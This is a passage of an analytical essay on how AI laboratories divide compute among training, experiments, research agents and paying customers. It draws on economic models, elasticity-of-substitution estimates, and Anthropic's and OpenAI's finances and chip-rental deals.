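If anything, its equations imply that the external share rises in the long run. Once the largest model has enough training to do every task at the lowest running cost, more training brings no benefit. A planner who maximizes consumption would then stop training and use all compute to run digital workers, which would take the external share to 100%. Before then, the direction depends on the parameters. For instance, if the gap between the start and the end of automation is narrow, each extra unit of training makes more tasks automatable. The end point assumes that capabilities have no further value once AI can do everything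 people do. Forecasters who expect laboratories to pursue much more capable systems than that would reject the assumption.

Epoch AI presented GATE's first results as preliminary and planned a follow-up paper on the model's predictions. *Announcing GATE* reported that investment in compute might exceed a tenth of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Epoch AI's published documentation for the model describes the same cycle of investment, training and deployment.

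### The AI Futures Project's later model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work. The model divides a company's compute among training, experiments and running AI that automates research, a category GATE lacks. It has no category for compute used to serve customers.

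The division is an assumption about how AI companies behave. The modelers considered calculating the best division within the model, but they lacked time and it was unclear what "best" should mean. If a company wanted the most capable AI model possible on December 31, it should use all its compute for experiments in the first part of the year and then switch all of it to training. The best division would therefore depend entirely on the deadline. Real companies release several models a year and can't stop training for months at a time.

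Even without a deadline, a well-run company should divide its chips between experiments and agents so that moving one chip either way would not speed up its research. A division fixed in advance might not meet this condition, so the model's forecasts may describe a company with too many agents for its experiments, or too few.

The changes since AI 2027 affect the timing of the shift more than its size. The December model forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the modelers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A delay of this length would push Dean's jump in research compute past 2027, unless companies had another reason to reallocate their chips. In January 2026, the modelers added a clarification of how their forecasts had changed.

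In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two more ways to estimate how close companies are to that milestone, based on the speed-up that AI already gives researchers and the revenue that AI companies earn. Using revenue to gauge the state of the technology doesn't show how many chips are needed to earn it, so the model still doesn't include the external share.

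The same group has also treated the split as something a government could set. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Dean and four co-authors proposed several ways to slow American AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those used internally. One way to enforce the pause would be to require companies to spend all their compute on inference, with a minimum for external use. Such a rule would sharply raise the external share, even at companies that would rather do research.

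### Cunningham's research inputs

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a July 2026 version of their paper, but the current version is from September.

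Their central quantity is research effort, which combines human researchers, experiment compute and inference by AIs that do research. Research effort improves algorithms. Better algorithms, together with training compute, make models more capable, which in turn adds to research effort. Progress accelerates on its own if each cycle produces a proportionally larger gain than the last.

The authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by 0.065 points, and that a 1% rise in research effort eventually yields a 1% gain in efficiency. For the gains to sustain themselves, a 0.065-point increase must therefore raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The newer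 Claude models score 16 points higher than the one from February 2025, so the reported gain works out to about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and the authors think the staff's report was too optimistic.

This model treats the mix of research inputs as a choice, at least implicitly. It assumes that a company gets its research effort at the lowest possible cost. Each input's share of research spending, written as a fraction, then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. A company that spends 20% of its research budget on running agents must therefore believe that 10% more agents would add about 2% to its research effort.

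The share spent on agents therefore matters here in a way that it doesn't in Dean's table. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates suggesting that one more point of capability is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more inference. If agents made up half of research spending, an improvement worth 30% more agents would raise research effort by 15%, just enough to reach the threshold. If the improvement were worth only 15% more agents, they would have to make up the entire research budget to reach it.

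Dean's company is far from either figure. At the end of 2027, its agents use 6% of all its compute, or about 7% of its R&D compute, and they account for a smaller share of its research spending, which includes salaries. On this calculation, one more point would increase its research effort by about 2% at most. Cunningham's model therefore can't easily explain the rapid progress in AI 2027 unless capability is worth much more than the older estimates suggest, or agents are much more valuable to the company than its spending on them implies.

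The calculation is too weak to settle the matter. The estimates of what a point is worth combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. These estimates also conflict with the survey figure, since a gain of 9% a point would require agents to account for 30% to 60% of research spending already, and the authors believe the share is still low. The threshold also assumes that the company adds no chips, whereas Dean's company doubles its fleet between the first and last quarters of 2027.

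The most useful figure would be the share of research spending that goes to agents, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. The closest evidence is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that inference for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly all of that compute.

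The model leaves out customer inference, so none of this determines what customers get. In its most complete version, the company's revenue rises only with the capability of its AI models, and the company spends that revenue on more compute for training, experiments and agents. Serving customers takes no chips away from research, so the company never has to choose how to divide its compute between the two. The authors list the decision to automate AI research among the things they still want to model.

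A laboratory that maximized its long-run profit would move chips from serving customers to research until the last chip in each use was worth the same. Finding that point requires estimating how much extra agents contribute when experiments are scarce, and how much a better model is worth outside the laboratory. The table shows how much of this comparison each model includes.

| Model | Categories of compute | Fixed or chosen split | Direction of the external share |
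|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Training; running AI for goods, services and research | Depends on the parameters a user enters | No forecast for a single laboratory |
| Erdil's rule | Training; inference | Chosen, for the lowest total compute | Open, because the rule doesn't divide inference between customers and agents |
| *GATE* | Training; running AI for economic tasks | Chosen, for the household's consumption over time | Varies with the parameters; 100% once more training has no value |
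| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Training; experiments; research agents | Fixed by assumption | None, because customers have no entry |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training; experiments; research agents | Research inputs chosen for the lowest cost; no choice between research and customers | None, because customers have no entry |

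## Whether automated research needs more agents or more experiments

A laboratory that has automated its research can use each new chip to run more agents or to test more of the ideas its agents already have. If a shortage of tests is the main limit on research, extra agents help little, and claim (d), that research agents use more inference than customers, is unlikely to come true. If better agents can make progress with fewer tests, their use of chips could grow for as long as they keep improving. In the standard economic formula for such choices, the answer depends mostly on one number, the elasticity of substitution.

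### The best ratio of agents to experiments

Let *L* be the research labor that agents supply, *E* the experiment compute, and *R* the research that results. The formula is

*R* = [*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*E*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor counts relative to experiments. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, labor and experiments are complements, so with a fixed amount of experiment compute, adding labor raises research output only up to a limit. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of experiments. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*).

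Both inputs come from the same pool of chips. Suppose a laboratory uses *x* chips for agents and *y* chips for experiments, and each agent chip yields *g* units of labor, so that *L* = *gx* and *E* = *y*. The split is best when one more chip would add the same amount of research in either use. This condition is

*a* *g*^ρ *x*^(ρ − 1) = (1 − *a*) *y*^(ρ − 1),

and solving it for the ratio gives

*x*/*y* = (*a*/(1 − *a*))^σ × *g*^(σ − 1).

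Making agents more productive has two opposing effects on the ratio of chips running agents to chips running experiments. The laboratory needs fewer chips for a given amount of agent labor, which frees chips for experiments. But because each unit of labor now takes fewer chips, the laboratory also wants more of it. The two effects cancel when σ, the elasticity of substitution between agent labor and experiments, equals 1. If σ is below 1, the saving in chips is larger and the ratio falls; if σ is above 1, the extra demand is larger and the ratio rises.

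A hypothetical laboratory has 100 chips for these two uses, with equal weights and *g* = 1, so it starts with 50 on each. Its agents then become 100 times as productive.

| σ | Best ratio of agents to experiments | Agent chips | Experiment chips | Growth in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls tenfold | 9 | 91 | 3.3-fold |
| 1 | unchanged | 50 | 50 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | rises tenfold | 91 | 9 | 30-fold |

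At σ = 0.5, a laboratory that kept its old split of chips between agents and experiments would only double its research. Moving 41 chips from agents to experiments would instead increase it 3.3-fold. Even infinitely productive agents could at most quadruple it, because every chip would already be running experiments.

This version leaves out human researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) counts labor as human researchers plus the agents that can replace them. Suppose people supply 100 units of labor in the same laboratory and σ is 0.5. The laboratory does best to run no agents while *g* is 1 or less. It should give agents 17 chips at *g* = 4, but only 8 at *g* = 100. The agents' share of research compute can therefore rise as agents become useful and later fall, even if experiments are the bottleneck throughout. A rapid increase in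 agent use at the start of automation is thus weak evidence about σ.

The productivity of experiments can change too. If each experiment chip yields *e* units of useful testing, *g*/*e* replaces *g* in the formula for the ratio. The value of *e* falls as models grow, because a realistic test takes more compute, and rises when agents choose their tests well.

### The ratio in AI 2027

In Dean's table for AI 2027, the ratio of agent compute to experiment compute rises from 0.25 in 2024 to 0.67 in 2026, then falls from 0.43 to 0.17 during 2027. The example with people has the same rise and fall. Dean held agents at 6% to leave chips for experiments, which amounts to assuming that σ is below 1, although he did not use a production function.

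How far σ falls below 1 depends on how much the agents improve. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the ratio falls to 0.4 of its starting value, so *g*^(σ − 1) must equal 0.4. The agents' output of tokens per chip grows only about 1.5-fold, which even at σ = 0 would lower the ratio only to two thirds of its starting value, so the tokens must also become more useful. If each chip's worth of agent labor becomes 10 times as productive over the year, the implied σ is 0.6. If it becomes 100 times as productive, σ is 0.8.

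The table's result for claim (d) is sensitive to σ. At σ = 1, the ratio would have stayed at 0.43, and agents would have had 12.3% of the company's compute in the last quarter instead of 6%, compared with 13% for customers. At any σ clearly above 1, agents would have had more compute than customers. AI 2027 therefore gives research agents less compute than customers because it assumes that experiments are hard to replace.

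That assumption is hard to reconcile with the forecast's pace of research. In Dean's forecast, AI multiplies the pace of research progress by 4 in the first quarter of 2027 and by 2,000 in the last, a 500-fold increase. Experiment compute grows only about fivefold over the same period. With σ at 0.8 and agents 100 times as productive, the formula gives a 12-fold increase in research. To reach 500-fold with the same agents and the same division of chips, the company would also have to get about 140 times as much out of each chip it uses for experiments. Superhuman researchers might manage this by choosing better experiments and learning more from small ones. But if they can, it is less clear that experiments would be scarce enough to need 35% of the compute.

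### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu, economists at MIT and Yale, made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI laboratories, to find out whether AI could improve itself explosively without more chips. They show that if σ is below 1, improvement explodes only if each advance makes the next proportional advance easier to find. They consider this implausible, because human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires much weaker conditions. A high σ therefore makes both very fast progress and a large share of compute for agents more likely.

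The method estimates σ from how a company responds to prices. A company that minimizes the cost of its research will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute and the company then uses 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years between 2014 and 2024 in which each was active, which gave them 27 observations. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and included sales and operations staff. The wage data are good for DeepMind, and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, because both published what they spent on staff. The other wages are estimates from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using at the time.

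They tested two versions of the formula. One uses the raw quantity of research compute and gives σ = 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. The other measures experiments in units of the company's own training runs, on the assumption that testing an idea for a large model takes a fairly large experiment, and gives σ = −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is worthless without extra experiments.

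The contradictory results come from the same trend, in which the laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than wages over the decade. Chips were getting cheaper relative to staff, so in the raw-compute version the laboratories appear to have replaced people with chips. But training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by such experiments, the laboratories shifted their spending towards the input that was becoming more expensive, as a company does when it can't do without that input.

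The table shows how both estimates change in Whitfill and Wu's other tests. It also shows how much a 100-fold improvement in agents would multiply the best ratio of agents to experiments under the raw-compute version.

| Test | σ, raw compute | Ratio multiplied by | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | 1,500 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 9 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | 1,900 | −0.13 |
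| DeepMind only | 2.30 | 390 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 3,400 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | 0.6 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their tests, which is true of the frontier-experiments version but not quite of the other. In the other version, a different way of calculating the price of compute brings σ below 1, which reverses the direction in which the laboratory should move its chips. With data from 2020 onwards, the margin of error includes 1. The 1,500-fold change in the ratio is not credible, because it comes from applying an estimate based on moderate price differences to a change far outside the data.

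The frontier-experiments version is more consistent, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a ratio from one news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. An error in the ratio does no harm if it is the same for every company and year. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so they had to estimate how laboratories use an input that does not vary in their data. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The equation's almost perfect fit to the data is not evidence for it, because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

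The one-third figure also depends on what counts as an experiment. Dean's table implies a tenth for 2024, while Denain and Wu's spending estimates imply a much higher ratio.

The frontier-experiments result is still worth taking seriously, because adding the size of training runs to the equation changed σ enormously. If raw compute were the right measure, it should have made no difference. Whitfill and Wu mention this, but they also point out that the raw-compute version has better data, and they don't favor either version.

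Both estimates also describe human researchers, since Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025. Agents might need more experiments than people do if they produce many ideas of uneven quality, or fewer if they learn more from each result. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ directly. A laboratory could run one by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing their progress.

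Later papers discuss the possible bottleneck but don't settle whether it exists. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Whitfill and Wu, list experiment compute among the things that could slow AI research, and they add a bottleneck that the formula above leaves out. If agents can do only some parts of the research, people have to do the rest, and extra inference is worth less unless the number of people grows with it. That would limit how many chips research agents can use even if experiments were easy to replace.

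*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that are combined in the single letter *g*. Greater efficiency gives a laboratory more AI labor from each chip, so it can do the same work with fewer chips. Greater capability reduces the part of research that only people can do, so the laboratory finds new work for its agents. The paper models only the replacement of human thinking by AI. It leaves the division of compute between agents, experiments and training to future research, and says that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labor.

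### How much an automated researcher would spend on experiments

A simpler argument compares costs. In an online discussion of research automation, one participant guessed that a laboratory with automated researchers would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference, and possibly much more if the agents did not have to reason at great length. If each automated researcher had 2,000 chips for experiments, at $2 per chip per hour, its experiments would cost about $35 million a year. The participant expected running the model to cost much less.

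A ratio of five to one means that agents get at most 0.2 chips for every chip used for experiments. In AI 2027, experiments get 2.3 times as much compute as agents in the first quarter and almost six times as much in the last, which is the only quarter when the ratio exceeds five to one.

The figure of 2,000 chips is an assumption, and AI 2027 reaches a similar ratio of experiment compute to inference compute with a much smaller one. At the end of 2027 in that scenario, OpenBrain has about 9 H100e of experiment compute for each copy of its model, and each copy takes about 1.5 H100e to run. At 2,000 chips each, the company's experiment compute would be enough for only about 2,600 automated researchers instead of 600,000. Under both assumptions, testing an idea takes several times as much compute as coming up with it. The ratio would be lower if models thought for hours before proposing a test.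 With 2,000 chips for experiments and 400 for inference per researcher, it would be five to one.

The same discussion included an argument that researchers could partly work around the bottleneck. Researchers who spend half their time writing code and half waiting for results would get only about 80% more done if they coded ten times faster and changed nothing else, because the waiting would take as long as before. But they would change how they work. They could run many small tests instead of a few large ones, and the laboratory could give more of its compute to the researchers who use it best. The elasticity is therefore probably higher over several years than over a few weeks. How much higher depends on whether small tests predict what happens in large models, which is also where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

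### Whether research could use the coming supply of agents

Chips built with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on today's most capable models. This estimate comes from Li and Bye (2026), *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, as given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. They calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips the memory could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

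Because the agents could work around the clock, they would provide as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computing power per agent, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. These figures assume the hardware does nothing else, and delays in building data centers could keep some of it out of use after 2027.

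Under AI 2027's assumptions, research agents would use little of this capacity. A company with 20% of the world's hardware that gave 6% of its compute to research agents could run between 400,000 and 2 million of them. OpenBrain's 600,000 copies are within that range, though the comparison is loose because they run much faster, on specially designed chips. Epoch AI believes the leading laboratories together now use less than half of the world's hardware. If they had half, and each gave research agents the same 6%, those agents would take up 3% of the world's capacity and number between 1 million and 5 million.

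The five-to-one ratio of experiment compute to agent compute sets a higher limit. Even if those laboratories stopped training models and serving customers, experiments would need five sixths of their compute, leaving at most a sixth for agents. That sixth is a twelfth of the world's capacity, enough to run roughly 3 million to 14 million agents. For research agents to use a quarter of the world's capacity, the laboratories would have to give them half of their own compute, which makes sense only if agents can replace a large share of the experiments.

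Suppose that the agents in the 100-chip laboratory have become 100 times as productive, and that it runs them on 9 chips and experiments on 91. It then buys another 82 chips and uses them all for agents, so that it has about ten times as many. At σ = 0.5 its research grows by 9%, and serving nearly any paying customer would be a better use of the new chips. At σ = 1.5 its research becomes almost six times as large, and serving few customers would be as good a use of the chips as running the agents.

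Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. New chips have more and faster memory, which helps agents that work with long texts more than it helps ordinary training. If experiments gain only from the extra operations, hardware alone made agents about 1.8 times as productive relative to experiments in that year. In that case, a laboratory should have cut the ratio of agent chips to experiment chips by a quarter at σ = 0.5, or raised it by a third at σ = 1.5.

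The real effect is probably smaller. Many experiments involve reinforcement learning, much of which is inference, so they also benefit from faster memory. The capacity figures are also theoretical. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, says that a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 achieved about half the calculated speed. It also says that growth should slow, because moving from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 multiplied each chip's capacity for agents by eight, while the next step, to the VR200, should multiply it by about 2.2.

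Whatever the value of σ, laboratories might run large numbers of research agents because they lack paying customers. Li and Bye calculate that using a fifth of the hardware to serve customers at current API prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year, and at current prices that would require only 4% to 8% of the hardware. The share would be higher if prices fell, since each dollar would buy more computing, but Li and Bye say that nobody can be sure demand will keep up with supply. A laboratory with idle chips could run more agents on them for only the price of electricity, so it might do so even when ten times as many agents add only 9% to its research.

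## Whether a laboratory gains more by selling its best model or keeping it

A laboratory with idle chips loses no revenue by running more research agents on them. Anthropic's customers, however, want more compute than it has, so each chip it uses for research could have earned money. A company short of chips must decide how many to use for customers. It must also decide whether to let customers use its best model, and the reasons for withholding a model differ from the reasons for reserving chips for research.

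### The case for keeping it

Stix and colleagues argue that AI companies may increasingly keep their most advanced systems to themselves, because those systems could do the work of AI researchers, who are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given 2029 as his median estimate for when his own job will be fully automated. If a company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, it might progress so fast that the income from selling access to its models would look small.

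The gains would also compound, so the leading company would pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues think that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, might gain a lead that no competitor could close.

Releasing a model helps competitors, who can use it in their own work and learn how far the leader has got. A company that wants to reach AGI first therefore has a reason to hold back both the model and any news of it.

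The "winner takes all" part of this argument favors selling. Stix and colleagues take the idea from the International AI Safety Report, which explains it by the difference between training and running costs. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run, so a leading developer can serve a huge number of people cheaply and leave little of the market to anyone else. A company can win this way only by selling, so the case for keeping a model has to rest on the research that the model makes possible.

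A laboratory can release its best model and still use it to automate its own research, since its agents work just as well after a public release. Withholding the model saves the chips that customers would have used, but high prices or strict usage limits would save them too. Withholding is necessary only to keep rivals from using the model or learning from it.

### Whether research is the most valuable work for AI

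In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the idea that AI will be most valuable for research and development. They note that labor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and private and public R&D together for about 0.4, or a fifth of the total. Growth in capital, such as machines and buildings, accounted for around half.

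Employers spend about 20 times as much on all labor as on R&D labor. If AI workers split the same way, only about one in 20 would do research of any kind, and only some of those would work on AI.

A company usually captures only part of the value of its research, because other companies benefit from its discoveries. Erdil and Barnett think this weakens the incentive to use AI for research. They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involve work such as handling samples, operating equipment and directing studies. They conclude that AI able to take over a researcher's whole job will be able to take over most other jobs too. In that case, customers will be willing to pay the most for a model when the laboratory would most like to keep it.

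These points are weaker objections for an AI laboratory than for research in general. AI research happens mostly on computers, so the tasks of medical scientists are a poor guide to it. A laboratory can also keep its methods secret, at least for a while, and so capture more of their value than a typical company. And it only has to decide how to use its next chip, not choose between all research and all other work. The first thousand research agents might be worth more than the last thousand customers, even if customers are worth far more in total.

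Erdil and Barnett also doubt that the gains would compound for long. They would put the chance of self-sustaining software progress at about even if it depended only on researchers' effort, but they think a shortage of chips for experiments would eventually stop the acceleration. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. With a value that low, they expect the efficiency of AI software to improve less than tenfold before progress stalls. Nobody knows whether AI laboratories resemble factories in this respect, and of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for laboratories, one is above 0.7 and the other is below it.

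Anthropic is nevertheless counting on compounding gains. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's October 2026 stock-market filing, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That makes research by its own models a way to keep its customers rather than a reason to do without them.

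### How long a model stays valuable

A model kept in-house still loses value as rivals catch up. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) compares leading models to infrastructure that wears out quickly. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months, from August 7 to December 11, 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5 to itself for those three months, it would have missed most of the time when the model could attract customers.

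Customers may also switch to a competitor quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about 2.5 times first-quarter revenue. Third-quarter revenue rose only 45%, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed largely because customers found Anthropic's models weaker than OpenAI's for a time, although he mentions claims that usage also drops in summer. A chip shortage may also have contributed.

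The same short lead limits what a company gains by denying its model to rivals. If rivals will have an equally good model in three months, withholding can delay them by about three months at most. That delay would matter enormously if automated research were already as fast as in the last months of AI 2027, but much less if agents speed up research by 50%. Whether withholding is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast the gains compound compared with how fast rivals catch up.

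### What a chip-hour earns

A laboratory should keep a chip-hour for research as long as its expected value there exceeds the gross profit from using it to serve customers. Gross profit is what customers pay minus the direct cost of serving them, which is mostly the cost of the chips.

For a fair comparison, the laboratory has to subtract the cost of the chip from the value of the research as well. If an hour of research is worth *v*, customers would pay *r* for the same hour, and the chip costs *k*, the rule is

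*v* − *k* > *r* − *k*,

which is the same as *v* > *r*. When *v* and *r* are both higher than *k*, the laboratory would do best to rent another chip and do both. It has to choose only when it can't get more chips or can't pay for them.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated what OpenAI earned from its chips during GPT-5's four months. They counted all of its products because the company's accounts don't separate one model from another. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of roughly $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that, before OpenAI paid Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an agreement.

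Anthropic's position in early 2026 was much better. The table compares the two companies, using figures that Tom's Hardware took from Anthropic's filing. Both companies' inference costs include the cost of serving free users.

| | OpenAI, August to December 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving users | $4 billion | at most $3.0 billion |
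| Gross margin | about 30% | at least 81% |
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving users | $1.50 | at least $5.40 |

Under the rule, OpenAI in late 2025 should have preferred research to sales if it expected a dollar of research compute to produce more than $1.50 of value. For Anthropic a few months later, the threshold was about $5.40, or roughly $4.40 after subtracting marketing costs and the fees it pays to companies that resell its models. Selling had become far more profitable, which should have shifted chips from research to sales unless research had also become more valuable.

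Anthropic still used about two thirds of its compute for training, research and its own staff, although it could have sold more. If it was following the rule, it expected each extra dollar of research compute to bring in more than four dollars. The four-dollar threshold is an average, though, and the next customers might have paid less than the existing ones. Interrupting a training run is also costly.

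A company can value research this highly without wanting to keep any model for itself, because much of the value of research comes from future sales. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, for research and customers together, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. In the following six months its gross profit was almost $14 billion. Without the 2025 research, it would have had only old models to sell. Using a large share of compute for research therefore doesn't prove that a company is turning away from its customers.

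OpenAI's research spending is harder to justify by the sales that followed. The company spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release, more than twice its gross profit over the next four months. Sevilla and colleagues point out that this research may also have contributed to later models, and that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and investors.

Free users are the easiest for a laboratory to give up. They used between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025. OpenAI serves them because some may become paying customers and because it can show them advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. A laboratory that came to value research more highly could tighten the limits on free use first. This would reduce its external share with little loss of revenue, and paying customers would keep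 access to its best model.

### Rented chips and borrowed money

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes. They rent it under long contracts, so they owe the money whether the chips serve customers or run experiments. Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver all the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic can't cancel its contracts with Google and Amazon unless they fail to meet their obligations, and it owes them a minimum amount even if it leaves the chips unused.

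Anthropic could pay for a period without customers, but not a long one. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That would cover the full cost of the five deals for around 15 months, with nothing left for salaries. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter. At that rate, the same money would last a little over three years. The share sale Anthropic was preparing in October could add as much as $100 billion.

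Borrowing lets a laboratory get chips long before customers have paid for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic. The company announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and investors arranged much of the financing before its revenue rose sharply.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. If the rent stops, the chips are sold, and Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the deployment, covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of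 the protected debt.

The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. Their developers lease the buildings to Fluidstack, which subleases them to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading laboratories' compute.

That conclusion doesn't show that lenders would pay for research without sales, because they lent to a company whose revenue was growing extremely fast and they expect that revenue to cover the rent. They have no say over how Anthropic uses the chips as long as it pays. But if Anthropic stopped selling its best models, the next lenders would take a much larger risk, and Broadcom and Google might be less willing to back them.

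Money could also become scarcer in general. Introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, The Information claimed that capital is replacing compute as the main bottleneck and noted that one gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion. These companies depend on raising money, which shapes their view of the problem. But in June 2026 Epoch AI found that spending on data centers and equipment by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or use savings to keep building at the same rate. Tighter credit would make a laboratory depend more on revenue from customers.

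Shareholders would have less power than lenders to stop Anthropic from putting research first. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity controlled by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

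### A laboratory that rents chips to its rivals

SpaceX, the rocket company, bought the AI laboratory xAI in February 2026 and now develops xAI's Grok models itself. It has chosen to rent out much of the capacity of its AI data centers, which are some of the largest in the world. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that SpaceX agreed in May to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month. A few weeks later, it agreed to rent Google about 110,000 for $920 million a month.

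Reflection, a startup that develops open models, is a third customer. It pays $150 million a month for newer chips in the Colossus 2 data center under a contract that runs through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic works out at about $5.30 per chip-hour. If SpaceX was applying the rule sensibly, it expected less than that from using those chips for Grok. Anthropic must have expected more. At its average customer revenue per dollar of compute for the first half of 2026, Anthropic would earn about $28 from an hour of compute that cost $5.30. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic pays more than usual for chips at short notice.

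Some of the rented chips may have been ones SpaceX no longer needed. Musk said he was comfortable leasing the Colossus 1 data center because training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Markman Capital Insight's *Anthropic Just Signed A Compute Deal With Elon Musk's SpaceX*, an investor newsletter. This explanation covers only part of the rentals. Colossus 1 has about 222,000 chips, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*, so Anthropic's 325,000 must include many from elsewhere. Reflection is also renting GB300s, which are among SpaceX's newest chips. Wccftech took the Reflection deal as a reason to doubt Grok's future.

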